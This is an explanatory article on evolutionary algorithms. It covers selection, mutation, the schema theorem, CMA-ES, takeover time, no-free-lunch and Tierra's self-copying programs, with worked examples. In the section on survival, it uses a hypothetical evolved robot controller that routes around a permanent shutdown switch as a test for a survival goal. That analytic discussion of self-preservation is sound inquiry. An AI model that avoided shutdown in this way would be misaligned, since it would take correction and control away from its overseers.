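# Evolutionary algorithms in machine learning and how engineers guide them

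## What an evolutionary algorithm does and what its engineer decides

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure that searches for good solutions to a problem by trial and error. It holds a collection of possible solutions, scores each one, copies some of the better ones with random changes, and scores the new copies. Alan Turing proposed "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948 (Eiben and Smith, *Evolutionary Algorithms*, 2012), and during the 1960s researchers in the United States and Germany independently built three versions of the idea. Engineers have since used evolutionary algorithms to draw up timetables, schedule airline crews, design structures and find the weights of neural networks.

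Whether programs produced by an evolutionary algorithm act to preserve themselves depends on the details of the algorithm, and people choose most of those details. The field takes its vocabulary from biology, and the worry that these programs will try to preserve themselves also comes from there, because animals are products of evolution and mostly act to stay alive.

### The loop

Each possible solution is a candidate. It may be a string of bits, a neural network, a program or an agent. The candidates present at one time form the population. A typical algorithm then runs as follows:

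1. Initialise: the program creates a first population, usually at random.
2. Evaluate: a fitness function, normally a rule that people have written, gives each candidate a score. The evaluator is whatever applies that rule: a piece of code, a test suite, a simulator or a person.
3. Select: the program picks parents from the population, with a bias toward high scores.
4. Vary: the program makes new candidates, the offspring, from the parents. Mutation changes one parent; crossover combines parts of several.
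5. Replace: the program scores the offspring and settles which candidates, old or new, make up the next population.
6. Stop: the program ends if a candidate has reached the target score or the budget has run out. Otherwise it goes back to step 3.

Selection thus happens at two points. Eiben and Schoenauer note in *Evolutionary Computing* that the program may pick the same parent many times in step 3, whereas in step 5 each candidate either goes through or "disappears for ever". Both steps reduce the diversity of the population, and variation restores it. The population would fill up with copies of the best string in the first batch if the program only selected, and would change at random if it only mutated.

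### One generation by hand

A simple example uses strings of six bits, where the fitness of a string is the number of ones in it. Theorists call this problem OneMax, and *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) describes it as the best-understood benchmark in runtime analysis, the branch of theory that counts how many steps such algorithms need. The solution is obviously 111111, but the example is useful because one can check every step.

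Suppose the random start produces these four strings:

- A = 010010, with 2 ones
- B = 110100, with 3 ones
- C = 000100, with 1 one
- D = 101101, with 4 ones

The mean score is 2.5. To choose parents, the program holds two-way tournaments: it draws two different strings at random, and the one with the higher score becomes a parent. There are six possible pairs. D wins the three that contain it, B wins two, A wins one and C wins none. Over four tournaments one should therefore expect two copies of D, about 1.3 of B, about 0.7 of A, and no copy of C. Each parent yields one child, which differs from it by a single bit at a random position, and the four children replace all four parents. One possible outcome:

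| Pair drawn | Winner | Position flipped | Child | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B 110100 | 3 | 111100 | 4 |
| C, D | D 101101 | 2 | 111101 | 5 |
| A, C | A 010010 | 5 | 010000 | 1 |
| B, D | D 101101 | 1 | 001101 | 3 |

The mean score has risen from 2.5 to 3.25 and the best from 4 to 5, although two of the four mutations were harmful. Harmful mutations become more common as the strings improve. If a string has k ones, a random flip adds a one with probability (6 − k)/6 and removes one with probability k/6, so the expected change is 1 − k/3, which is negative for any string with more than three ones. For 111101, five of the six possible flips lower the score. Since mutation lowers scores on average above three ones, any sustained rise beyond that point has to come from the tournaments.

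### The same loop with a different fitness function

Now change one line of the program. The score of a string is no longer its number of ones but the number of positions at which it agrees with 010011. Mathematically this is hardly a change at all: *Optimal Static Mutation Strength Distributions for the (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm on OneMax* (2021) treats counting ones as equivalent to minimising the Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two strings differ) to any string one cares to pick. Under the new rule A scores 5, B and C score 2 each, and D scores 1. Keep everything else as it was, down to the random draws:

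| Pair drawn | Winner | Position flipped | Child | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A 010010 | 3 | 011010 | 4 |
| C, D | C 000100 | 2 | 010100 | 3 |
| A, C | A 010010 | 5 | 010000 | 4 |
| B, D | B 110100 | 1 | 010100 | 3 |

Mean agreement with the target rises from 2.5 to 3.5, while the mean number of ones falls from 2.5 to 2. The same string D had two children in the previous run and has none in this one.

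The second run also shows a weakness of full replacement. The best score fell from 5 to 4 because the program discarded A, and both of A's children had lost a correct bit. An engineer can prevent this by copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism.

Software for evolutionary algorithms takes advantage of this separation. *GUIDE* (2007) describes a graphical tool for building these algorithms. The tool separates the parts that depend on the problem (the encoding, the variation and the fitness function) from an "evolution engine", which handles selection and replacement and works with any objects that have a fitness.

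### Genotype, phenotype and local optima

In the bit-string example, the string is itself the solution, but usually it encodes one. Eiben and Smith give the example of the integer 18, whose binary code is 10010. The integer is the phenotype, the solution in the original problem's terms, and the code is the genotype, which the program stores and mutates. If the task is to maximise x², the evaluator decodes 10010 to 18 and returns a score of 324. With neural networks, the genotype may be a long list of weights and the phenotype the working network.

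The encoding matters because it determines which solutions are close together. Flipping the last bit of 10010 changes 18 to 19, while flipping the first changes it to 2. This can prevent the algorithm from finding the best solution. If the best integer is 16 and fitness drops by one for every unit of distance from it, 15 is only one unit away, but its code is 01111 and the code for 16 is 10000, so all five bits differ. One flip can turn 15 into 14, 13, 11, 7 or 31, all of which are farther from 16. So 15 is a local optimum, fitter than every solution one flip away but less fit than 16. If the population consists entirely of copies of 01111 and the program always keeps the best of parents and offspring, one-bit mutation will never move it away from 15. A binary code in which consecutive integers always differ by exactly one bit removes this local optimum without changing the problem.

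Stronger mutation also helps in principle. If each bit flips independently with probability 1/5, a child of 01111 lands on 10000 with probability 1/3125. Eiben and Smith mention theorems that guarantee that the best solution will eventually be found if variation can reach every genotype, and add that many researchers think these theorems have little practical importance. If a hundred bits must all flip together, each with probability 1/100, the chance per child is 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small to be useful in practice.

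A population offers some protection against getting stuck on a local optimum, since its members can occupy several peaks at once and crossover can jump between them, according to the *Introduction* to *Neuroevolution*, a 2025 textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen. But the next chapter, *The Basics*, acknowledges that in practice most of the surviving elite tends to converge on a local optimum over time. Where there are no local optima to avoid, a population may be a waste of effort. On OneMax, the simplest arrangement, which keeps the better of one parent and one child, outperforms other evolutionary algorithms that use the same bitwise mutation. *On Proportions of Fit Individuals in Population of Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) treats this result as well known.

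Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, normally improves a single set of weights. Backpropagation computes the derivative of an error measure with respect to every weight, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The evolutionary version in the *Introduction* instead starts from 100 random sets of weights, tests each on the task, keeps the best 20 and fills the other 80 places with mutated recombinations of them. It needs only a score, not a derivative, so the evaluator can be a game, a simulator or a pass/fail test that can't be differentiated. The drawback is that each evaluation produces only one number for a whole candidate, whereas backpropagation produces a direction for every weight. Some evolution strategies are closer to gradient descent, because they use the scores of the whole population to estimate a gradient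 and then follow it, as *The Basics* explains.

### The engineer's decisions

The engineer has to specify every part of the loop before it will run. The table lists the main decisions, with the choice from the OneMax example beside each.

| Decision | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Six bits | Which solutions the search can reach, and which are neighbours |
| Starting population | Four random strings | Where the search begins and how varied it is |
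| Variation | One random flip per child | How far children land from their parents |
| Evaluator | A count of ones | What counts as improvement |
| Selection rule | Two-way tournaments; children replace parents | How quickly high scorers take over, and whether the program can lose its best candidate |
| Stopping rule | One generation | How much computation to spend |
| Result used | The best string, 111101 | What leaves the program and goes into service |

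The evaluator matters most. Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that computing fitness takes up 99% of the total computation in most real-world problems, and note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem in the algorithm. If the engineer wants a bridge to be cheap but scores only its strength, cost has no influence on which designs the program keeps. Omissions like this have caused some famous failures. A candidate's score can also depend on how it performs against changing opponents, so it need not be fixed in advance. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) finds, however, that much of the work on evolving neural networks still evaluates agents against relatively explicit objectives.

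For variation, theory can put a price on a bad choice. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis* considers OneMax with strings of n bits, one parent, and one child per step. Each bit flips with probability c/n, and the program redraws whenever no bit flips at all. For long strings the expected number of steps is at least about

((e^c − 1)/c) · n ln n.

For a thousand bits, the formula gives roughly 12,000 steps at c = 1, 22,000 at c = 2 and 93,000 at c = 4. Most engineers have no such formula for their own problem. Eiben and Smith say that a well-designed algorithm can do orders of magnitude better than one with poor settings, and that people mostly pick settings by convention, habit or a few small experiments.

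Engineers can also adjust selection pressure. If each tournament in the example had included all four strings, D would have been the only parent of the next generation, and the population would have lost whatever was useful in A and B. To avoid such losses, engineers commonly give weak candidates a small chance of reproducing. The starting population tends to matter less. Engineers can seed it with known good solutions, but Eiben and Smith doubt that this is usually worth the effort, since a random population typically reaches the same level within a few generations. Progress is fast early in a run and levels off later, so there is less to gain from very long runs.

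Chance affects the outcome so much that Eiben and Schoenauer call the results of a single run meaningless, and say that a typical analysis covers more than 15 independent runs. How the engineer should judge those runs depends on the job. For a one-off design, one excellent answer is enough, and a wide spread between runs is even welcome. A firm that reschedules its crews every day needs a good result each time. When the final population offers several different trade-offs, a person may choose among them.

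Whoever makes these decisions has control of reproduction, the power to decide which systems are copied, changed or discarded. In the OneMax example, the program's author has all of that power.

### Three senses of survival

Textbook prose can obscure the difference between natural evolution and an evolutionary algorithm. Eiben and Smith introduce natural evolution as a population of individuals "that strive for survival and reproduction" and then compare those individuals to candidate solutions. In their scheme, an animal's fitness corresponds only to the quality of a solution. *Differences in the Concept of Fitness Between Artificial Evolution and Natural Selection* warns of a terminological conflict over the word "fitness". The two processes also differ in substance. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* points out that natural evolution had no prior goal of making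 the cheetah fast. Stealth or a different metabolism might have served as well, and one can say that the design was "for speed" only in hindsight. An engineer who writes a fitness function for speed chooses that goal in advance.

"Survival" can mean three things here. A candidate is retained if the algorithm keeps or copies it. It shows survival-like behaviour if it behaves in ways that make it more likely to persist or be copied, whether or not it represents that outcome. It has a survival goal if it has an aim of its own to continue existing, and that aim guides its choices across situations.

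Suppose that an elitist version of the program carries 111101 through the next ten generations. The string does nothing to bring this about, because it has no behaviour. In Eiben and Smith's account, individuals are static objects and only the population adapts. Retention therefore doesn't imply survival-like behaviour. It doesn't imply an aim either, since it would be very odd to credit six bits with one.

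The string was kept because of its five ones, so it does have a trait that aids its persistence under that scoring rule. But whether a trait aids persistence depends on the evaluator as much as on the candidate. D's four ones got it two children when the program counted ones, and no children when the program compared strings with 010011. Having a trait is also different from behaving, which requires a candidate that acts.

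An evolved controller for a walking robot might be scored on distance covered, with each trial ending if the robot falls. Controllers that steer away from ledges walk farther, so they score higher and leave more copies. Selection therefore favours this survival-like behaviour, even if the controller doesn't represent copying or its own continued existence. Testing for a survival goal would require varying the threat, for instance by placing a switch in the robot's path that permanently shuts the controller down. A controller that had only evolved to avoid ledges would walk over the switch, whereas one that had a survival goal and knew enough to recognise what the switch does would go round it, even if the detour reduced the distance it covered.

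An evolutionary algorithm can retain a candidate that has no desire to survive, such as the bit string. Selection among more complex candidates, such as agents that plan, may produce survival-like behaviour or survival goals, but only experiments on such agents can show how often. A survival goal also doesn't guarantee that a candidate is retained. A program that kept itself running to avoid ending would exceed its time limit and get no score from an evaluator that scores only finished runs.

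## The classical algorithms, 1960s to 2001

Four groups of researchers founded the field, and each evolved a different kind of candidate. Starting in the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel's group in California evolved small prediction machines, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin evolved engineering designs, and John Holland in Michigan evolved strings of bits. John Koza's genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, followed around 1990. In all four groups, people controlled how candidates reproduced.

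### Fogel's finite-state machines

Fogel thought that intelligent behaviour depends on predicting one's environment. *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965) proposed to reach artificial intelligence by evolving finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states. When it receives a symbol, the symbol and the current state determine its output and next state. Fogel treated the output as a prediction of the next symbol in a sequence.

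The algorithm starts with an arbitrary machine and mutates it, for instance by adding a state, deleting one or changing an output. It runs both parent and offspring on the sequence observed so far, and the one with the higher score becomes the new parent. From time to time, the current parent predicts the next symbol. The algorithm then adds the true symbol to the sequence and continues evolving the machine.

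Fogel and Fogel (1986), in *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, a report for the US Army, describe a run that predicted every symbol of the repeating sequence 101110011101 correctly after the 170th prediction. They then corrupted the sequence by changing each symbol with probability one sixth, which limits even a perfect predictor to about 83% accuracy. The best of ten runs reached about 65%. The machines grew to the maximum of 25 states because the score rewarded fitting the noise as much as fitting the pattern. On the sequence 101001000..., where the runs of zeros keep getting longer, the machines drifted toward predicting zero every time. That strategy misses the rule, but its score improves as the ones become rarer.

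Some improvements came from settings the researchers changed by hand. To discourage needless complexity, Fogel and Fogel subtracted 0.01 from a machine's score for each state, and one run then found a perfect eight-state predictor by the 63rd prediction. When they set the chance of adding a state to 30% and of deleting one to 10%, five of ten runs produced perfect predictors, compared with none in thirty earlier runs.

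### Evolution strategies and the one-fifth rule

Rechenberg and Schwefel wanted to improve physical designs, such as the shape of a jointed plate in a wind tunnel, where they could measure the drag but had no formula for it. Their simplest evolution strategy keeps one parent, a list of n real numbers. It makes a child by adding a random amount to each number. These amounts are drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the step size. The better of parent and child becomes the next parent.

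The right value of σ changes as the search gets closer to the optimum. Rechenberg's one-fifth success rule increases σ if more than a fifth of recent children improve on their parents and reduces it if fewer do. One version multiplies σ by 1.1⁴, about 1.46, after each success and divides it by 1.1 after each failure. Four failures cancel one success, so σ settles where about one child in five is an improvement.

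To see where the fifth comes from, suppose that the task is to get as close as possible to a single point, that the parent is at distance R from it, and that n is large. A mutation has one component along the line to the optimum, which is as likely to help as to hurt. Its other n − 1 components point sideways, and together they lengthen the distance by about nσ²/(2R). Write s for σn/R. Measured in units of R/n, the mutation gains sz − s²/2, where z is a standard normal random number, so the child is better whenever z exceeds s/2. A failed child gains nothing and loses nothing, because the parent stays. Averaging over z gives these figures:

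| Step size s | Chance that the child is better | Mean gain, in units of R/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.04 |
| 1.22 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 1.68 | 20% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.09 |

Tiny steps succeed almost half the time but make little progress, and big steps usually overshoot. In the example above, progress is fastest when 27% of steps succeed. Rechenberg also analysed a narrow corridor, where the best rate is about 18%. One fifth is a compromise between the two, and using it in the first case loses only about 7% of the possible progress.

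The rule can fail where successes are rare for reasons other than a large step size. On a sharp ridge, most directions make things worse at any practical step size, so the rule keeps shrinking σ and the search may stall far from the optimum. Schwefel later tried giving each candidate its own step size, which mutates along with it. The engineer no longer sets σ directly but still decides how fast it can change.

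### Genetic algorithms and the schema theorem

Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, note that Holland designed genetic algorithms to study adaptation in natural systems, and that most later ones were built for optimisation. Holland's candidates were strings, usually of bits, and he relied heavily on crossover. In one-point crossover, the program cuts two parents at the same random position and exchanges their tails. In the earlier example, where the score is the number of ones, cutting B = 110100 and D = 101101 after the second bit gives 111101 and 100100. The first child has five ones, more than either parent, without any mutation.

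Holland explained the effect of such exchanges with schemata. A schema is a pattern with fixed bits in some positions and asterisks, meaning "either value", in the others. The string 101101 is an instance of 10\*\*\*\*, of 1\*\*\*\*1 and of 62 other schemata, so each evaluation gives some evidence about many patterns at once. The schema theorem gives a lower bound on the expected number of instances of a schema H in the next generation, if parents are chosen in proportion to their fitness:

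E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · [f(H, t) / f̄(t)] · [1 − p_c · δ(H)/(l − 1)] · (1 − p_m)^o(H)

Here m(H, t) is the current number of instances of H, f(H, t) is their average fitness and f̄(t) is the average fitness of the population. The strings have l bits, p_c is the probability of crossover and p_m is the probability that each bit mutates. The order o(H) is the number of fixed bits, and the defining length δ(H) is the distance between the outermost fixed bits. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb summarise the inequality as a growth factor from selection multiplied by a probability of surviving crossover and mutation.

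In the first population of the earlier example, with scores 2, 3, 1 and 4, only D matches 10\*\*\*\*. Its fitness is 4 and the mean is 2.5, so selection alone should give 1.6 copies. If every pair of parents crosses over, one of the five possible cuts falls between the two fixed bits. With a mutation rate of 1% per bit, the bound is 1.6 × 0.8 × 0.98, or about 1.25, so the schema should spread. D is also the only match for 1\*\*\*\*1, but every cut separates that schema's fixed bits, so the bound is zero. The theorem therefore favours short patterns with few fixed bits and above-average fitness, which Holland called building blocks.

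The theorem is correct, but people have often drawn too much from it. It bounds how many instances of a schema are lost but doesn't count those gained. If D crosses with B, the child that takes its head from B and its tail from D is an instance of 1\*\*\*\*1 wherever the cut falls, because B also starts with a one. The theorem also covers only one generation. In the same population, the schema 1\*\*\*\*\* has two instances with mean fitness 3.5, and so a growth factor of 1.4. If that factor held for three generations, there would be 5.5 instances in a population of four. The schema's advantage shrinks as it spreads, because the population's mean fitness rises.

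A more serious limitation is that good building blocks don't always combine into a good solution. For example, suppose that in a three-bit problem 111 scores 8, 000 scores 7, strings with one 1 score 5 and strings with two 1s score 0. In a population with equal numbers of all eight strings, those starting with 0 average 4.25 and those starting with 1 average 3.25. The same is true of the other two positions. Selection therefore favours zeros everywhere and leads toward 000, although 111 is better. Goldberg and Deb reply that a genetic algorithm can still solve such a problem if the three bits are close enough together for crossover to treat them as a unit. That is true, but an engineer would need to know which bits belong together before choosing the encoding. And since the inequality holds for every fitness function, including one that assigns scores at random, it can't by itself show that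 a genetic algorithm searches better than random guessing.

### Genetic programming

Koza evolved programs represented as trees. The inner nodes are functions such as addition or multiplication, and the leaves are inputs or constants. The expression x·x + 1 is a tree with + at the top, a multiplication subtree on one side and the leaf 1 on the other. The trees can vary in size and shape, but the engineer chooses which functions and leaves they can contain.

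Subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent and swaps everything below the two nodes. Suppose the target is x² + x + 1 and the evaluator adds up the errors at x = 0, 1 and 2. One parent is x·x + 1 and the other is (x + 1)·2. Each has a total error of 3. If crossover swaps the leaf 1 in the first parent with the subtree (x + 1) in the second, the children are x·x + (x + 1), which matches the target exactly, and 1·2, which has a total error of 7.

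Every function must accept any value a subtree might return, or most children would crash. Koza therefore used a "protected" division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero. Subtree crossover produces more novelty than bit-string crossover. Two identical bit strings can only produce copies of themselves, but two copies of x·x + 1 can produce x·x + x·x and 1 + 1 because the swap points may differ. However, a subtree that worked well in one program may be useless in another, and trees tend to grow without getting better. Koza limited their depth, much as Fogel and Fogel penalized their machines for extra states.

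### CMA-ES

Rechenberg's strategy uses a single step size for all directions, which can be very inefficient. When minimising x² + 10,000y², for example, a step that suits x is a hundred times too long for y. An engineer who knew this could rescale the variables. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier set out in full in 2001, learns the scaling during the run.

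Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, derives a later version of the algorithm, in which the population consists of samples from a Gaussian distribution:

x_k = m + σ · N(0, C), for k = 1, ..., λ

The mean m is the current best guess, σ is the overall step size, and the covariance matrix C describes the shape of the cloud of samples, meaning how far it stretches in each direction and how the variables vary together. After scoring the λ samples, the program updates all three.

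The new mean is a weighted average of the μ best samples, with larger weights for better ones:

m_new = Σ w_i x_i

This step combines selection and crossover, because several parents contribute to one average.

To update C, the program measures each selected step from the old mean m, as y_i = (x_i − m)/σ, and makes similar steps more likely. Hansen shows why the choice of mean matters with an example in which the program draws 150 samples on a uniform slope and selects the best 50. Measured from the old mean, the selected points spread out along the slope, so the cloud stretches in the direction of progress. If the program used the selected points' own average instead, the cloud would shrink in that direction and the search could stop too early.

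A small population gives only a rough estimate of C, so the program also keeps a fading record of how the mean has moved, called the evolution path:

p_c,new = (1 − c_c) p_c + √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) · (m_new − m)/σ

The constant c_c sets how quickly old movements fade, and μ_eff = 1/Σw_i² is the effective number of parents. The path adds information because the products y_i y_iᵀ are the same for a step and its opposite. Repeated movement in one direction lengthens the path, while movement back and forth cancels out. The full update, in the form used by *RCMAES* (2026), a variant for a 2026 optimisation competition, is

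C_new = (1 − c_1 − c_μ) C + c_1 p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ

The first term keeps most of the old matrix, the second adds the path and the third adds the selected steps. Hansen gives an example with two variables, where C starts as the identity matrix and the learning rate is 0.17. The program uses only one selected step, (−0.59, −2.2). The variance along that step rises from 1 to about 1.71, and the variance at right angles to it falls to 0.83. Rates in real use are much lower. For ten variables, c_1 is about 0.02 because the matrix has 55 separate entries to learn.

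That is too slow for the overall scale, so σ has its own update. The program keeps a second path, p_σ, after rescaling each movement of the mean so that all directions count equally, and compares its length with the length to be expected if selection were random:

σ_new = σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ) · (‖p_σ‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

The constants c_σ and d_σ control how fast σ changes. If the path is longer than expected, successive steps are pointing the same way and fewer, longer steps would cover the same distance, so σ grows. If it is shorter, the steps are cancelling each other, so σ shrinks. Like the one-fifth rule, this method sets the step size from recent results, but it uses the directions of successive steps rather than how often children are fitter than their parents.

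Hansen claims that CMA-ES brings savings of orders of magnitude on badly scaled problems, but acknowledges that it can end in a local optimum and that its step-size control does poorly under heavy noise. For n parameters, the covariance matrix has about n²/2 separate entries, so evolution strategies for large neural networks usually do without it.

### Selection pressure and takeover time

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so adding 100 to every score does not change its behavior. Holland's fitness-proportionate selection lacks this property because it chooses each parent with probability equal to its share of the population's total fitness. With scores of 2, 3, 1 and 4, the best string fills an average of 1.6 of the four parent slots. With scores of 102, 103, 101 and 104, it fills an average of 1.01, so selection barely favors it. An outlier can instead make selection too strong.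 If one candidate in a population of 100 scores 1,000 and the rest score 1, it supplies about 91% of the parents in a single generation.

Tournament selection avoids both problems, because only the order of the scores matters. The engineer sets the pressure through the tournament size s: as Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, put it, more competitors mean more pressure. (Tournaments do need a single ranking, which is hard to supply when candidates have several scores.)

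One measure of the pressure is the takeover time. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds until copies of the best candidate fill the population, if there is one such candidate at the start and selection acts alone. For tournaments the calculation is short. Let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best. A tournament with s random entrants has a winner from this group only if all s entrants come from it, so Q becomes Q^s after one generation and Q^(s^t) after t generations. In a population of n, Q starts at 1 − 1/n. Setting the final value to 1/n and solving for t gives the approximation of Goldberg and Deb:

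t* ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For n = 100 the numerator is 4.61 + 1.53 = 6.13. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 8.8 generations for tournaments of two, and dividing by ln 7 gives about 3.2 for tournaments of seven. The expected share of the best candidate grows like this:

| Generation | Tournaments of 2 | Tournaments of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 8% | 97% |
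| 6 | 47% | 100% |
| 9 | 99% | 100% |

Proportionate selection can be far slower. If the hundred scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula, n ln n − 1, gives about 460 generations. The best candidate starts with about twice the mean score, so at first it spreads as fast as it would in two-way tournaments. But once only the top few scores remain, it gains only about 1% per generation on a rival scoring 0.99.

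A fast takeover isn't necessarily good, because the best of the original hundred has displaced the other 99, and a much better solution may have required parts of several of them. The worse half of the population supplies a quarter of the parents with tournaments of two, but only (1/2)⁷, less than 1%, with tournaments of seven. Most of what was useful in that half then disappears, and any bad bits in the winner spread along with its good ones. Once every string has the same value at some position, crossover can't restore the other value, and only a mutation can. Goldberg and Deb point out that the wait for a mutation is short for a single bit but grows exponentially with the number of bits that must change together.

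Strong selection does have one advantage. According to the schema theorem, a schema that grows by a factor of seven per generation can survive even if crossover and mutation destroy 85% of its copies. Goldberg and Deb found similar growth rates in Genitor, an algorithm by Darrell Whitley that always replaces the worst member of the population. They suspected that Whitley had turned to very large or multiple populations because this fast growth caused premature convergence.

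Weak selection doesn't preserve diversity indefinitely either. In a finite population, some candidates leave no offspring by chance, so variants disappear even when all scores are equal. This is called genetic drift. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies it under proportional, ranking and tournament selection, and says it directly affects how well genetic algorithms perform.

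### The no-free-lunch theorem

With so many algorithms and settings available, it is natural to ask which is best. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that over all possible problems, none is. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the result as follows. For any algorithms a and b, any number of evaluations m, any performance measure c and any value k,

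Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

The sum runs over every function f from a finite set X of candidates to a finite set of scores. Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores from algorithm a's first m evaluations, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side is therefore the number of functions on which an algorithm achieves performance k, and the two numbers are always equal.

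The theorem assumes that the algorithm learns about f only by evaluating candidates and never evaluates the same candidate twice. Evolutionary algorithms often do repeat evaluations, but a program can meet this condition by storing past results. Performance must depend only on the scores seen, so computing time doesn't count. Every function gets equal weight. The possible candidates and scores must also be finite in number, which Wolpert and Macready note is always true on a digital computer. In continuous spaces, according to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), whether the result holds depends on how one generalises it.

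A small case shows why the theorem is true. There are four strings of two bits, and if each scores 0 or 1, there are 16 possible fitness functions. Suppose an algorithm tries 00 and it scores 1. Eight functions remain, and 01 scores 1 in four of them and 0 in the other four. The same is true of 10 and 11, so the first result doesn't help in choosing the next string. Any algorithm that tries two different strings will find at least one that scores 1 in 12 of the 16 functions. For the same reason, an algorithm that always moves to the worst neighbour finds high scores as often, on average, as one that always moves to the best.

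The average is also very poor, at about 6 × 10²⁹ evaluations for strings of a hundred bits with one optimum. Igel and Toussaint give the expected number of evaluations needed to find an optimum as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), where n is now the number of optimal candidates. A simple evolutionary algorithm needs only about 1,250 steps to maximise the number of ones in a hundred-bit string, or about 800 if it redraws every child in which no bit has flipped, as the formula in the previous section assumes. It is fast because flipping one bit changes the score by only one, so nearby strings have similar scores.

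Each classical algorithm contains assumptions of this kind. Gaussian mutation assumes that small changes usually have small effects. One-point crossover assumes that bits that work together are close together on the string. CMA-ES works best when an ellipse roughly describes the landscape around the optimum. In genetic programming, the engineer's choice of functions is a guess about what a solution will contain. Wolpert and Macready conclude that if engineers know something about a problem but don't build that knowledge into the algorithm, they have no formal assurance that it will work at all. They are also wary of generalising from an algorithm's success on a few test problems.

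One objection is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible functions, most of which are patternless lists of scores. Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces such a sample. Igel and Toussaint make the objection precise by showing that, when the functions in a class are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on the class only if it is closed under permutation. A class is closed under permutation if reassigning the scores of any function in it to different candidates always gives a function that is also in the class. In the two-bit example, only 31 of the 65,535 possible classes have this property.

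Real problems might still fall into the rare classes that are closed under permutation. But Igel and Toussaint also prove that a class is not closed under permutation if its functions are less steep, or have fewer local optima, than rearranging their scores would allow. Most engineering problems plausibly meet a condition like that, since changing a wing's length by a millimetre doesn't turn the best design into the worst. If some functions are likelier than others, the equality holds only when all rearrangements of the same scores are equally likely, which is no more realistic.

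So the objection refutes the claim that all algorithms are equally good in practice, but it doesn't identify the better ones. Wolpert and Macready answer that the existence of structure doesn't justify choosing a particular algorithm unless engineers know what the structure is and the algorithm matches it. A smooth landscape is a reason to prefer small mutations to random guessing, but not to prefer crossover to mutation, or tournaments of seven to tournaments of two. To make those choices, engineers need more specific knowledge of the problem or experiments on similar problems.

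## Programs that copy themselves, from Tierra in 1990 onward

In all the algorithms described so far, a main program does the copying. The string 111101 contains no instructions for making another 111101, and it multiplies only because the algorithm duplicates high-scoring strings. Around 1990, researchers began building systems in which each candidate is a program that copies itself by running its own instructions, and nobody assigns the programs scores.

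Without a score, a program's fitness is the number of copies it leaves, which is called implicit, or emergent, fitness. Experimenters influence this number by setting how much memory there is, how the programs share the processor and when the system deletes them, but they don't list the traits they want. Any trait that helps a program get copied under those conditions becomes more common, and often the only way to identify it is to read the code of the most-copied programs.

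### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote Tierra, a system of programs that copy themselves. The copyright notice in his manual, *Tierra.doc* (1998), starts in 1990. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray argued that if a simulator copies its candidates, its author must also set the rules of selection in advance, and that such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection".

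Tierra's programs run on a virtual computer. Ray chose this partly for safety, because self-copying code that evolved in real machine language might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He also needed a language whose programs could survive mutation, since almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions. A jump contains a short pattern, such as 0001, instead of a numerical address, and the machine goes to the nearest place in memory that has the complementary pattern, 1110.

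Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts the two addresses to get its length, requests a free block of memory that size, and copies itself into it one instruction at a time. A final instruction gives the block its own virtual processor, so there are now two programs. The first copy takes 839 steps and later ones take 813.

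Tierra's programs compete for memory, which holds about 60,000 instructions. The descendants of one ancestor fill 80% of it within about 400,000 steps, when they number about 375. From then on, a routine called the reaper deletes programs from the top of a queue, which new programs join at the bottom. A program moves up one place when it causes an error and down one when it succeeds at certain difficult instructions, so the reaper mostly removes old and faulty programs.

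The programs also compete for processor time, which a routine called the slicer hands out in turns. Ray could make all turns equal or make them longer for longer programs. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a later and fuller account, reports that one run evolved a program of 22 instructions that copies itself in 146 steps. The ancestor has 80 instructions and needs 839 steps. With equal turns, the short program reproduces 839/146 = 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. If turns are proportional to length, the ancestor needs 839/80 = 10.5 units of time and the short program 146/22 = 6.6, so it reproduces only about 1.6 times as fast. Ray never told Tierra to prefer short programs, but equal turns in effect favored them.

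Variation comes from random errors. Tierra flips about one bit for every 10,000 instructions it executes, and about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy.

### Parasites and counter-parasites

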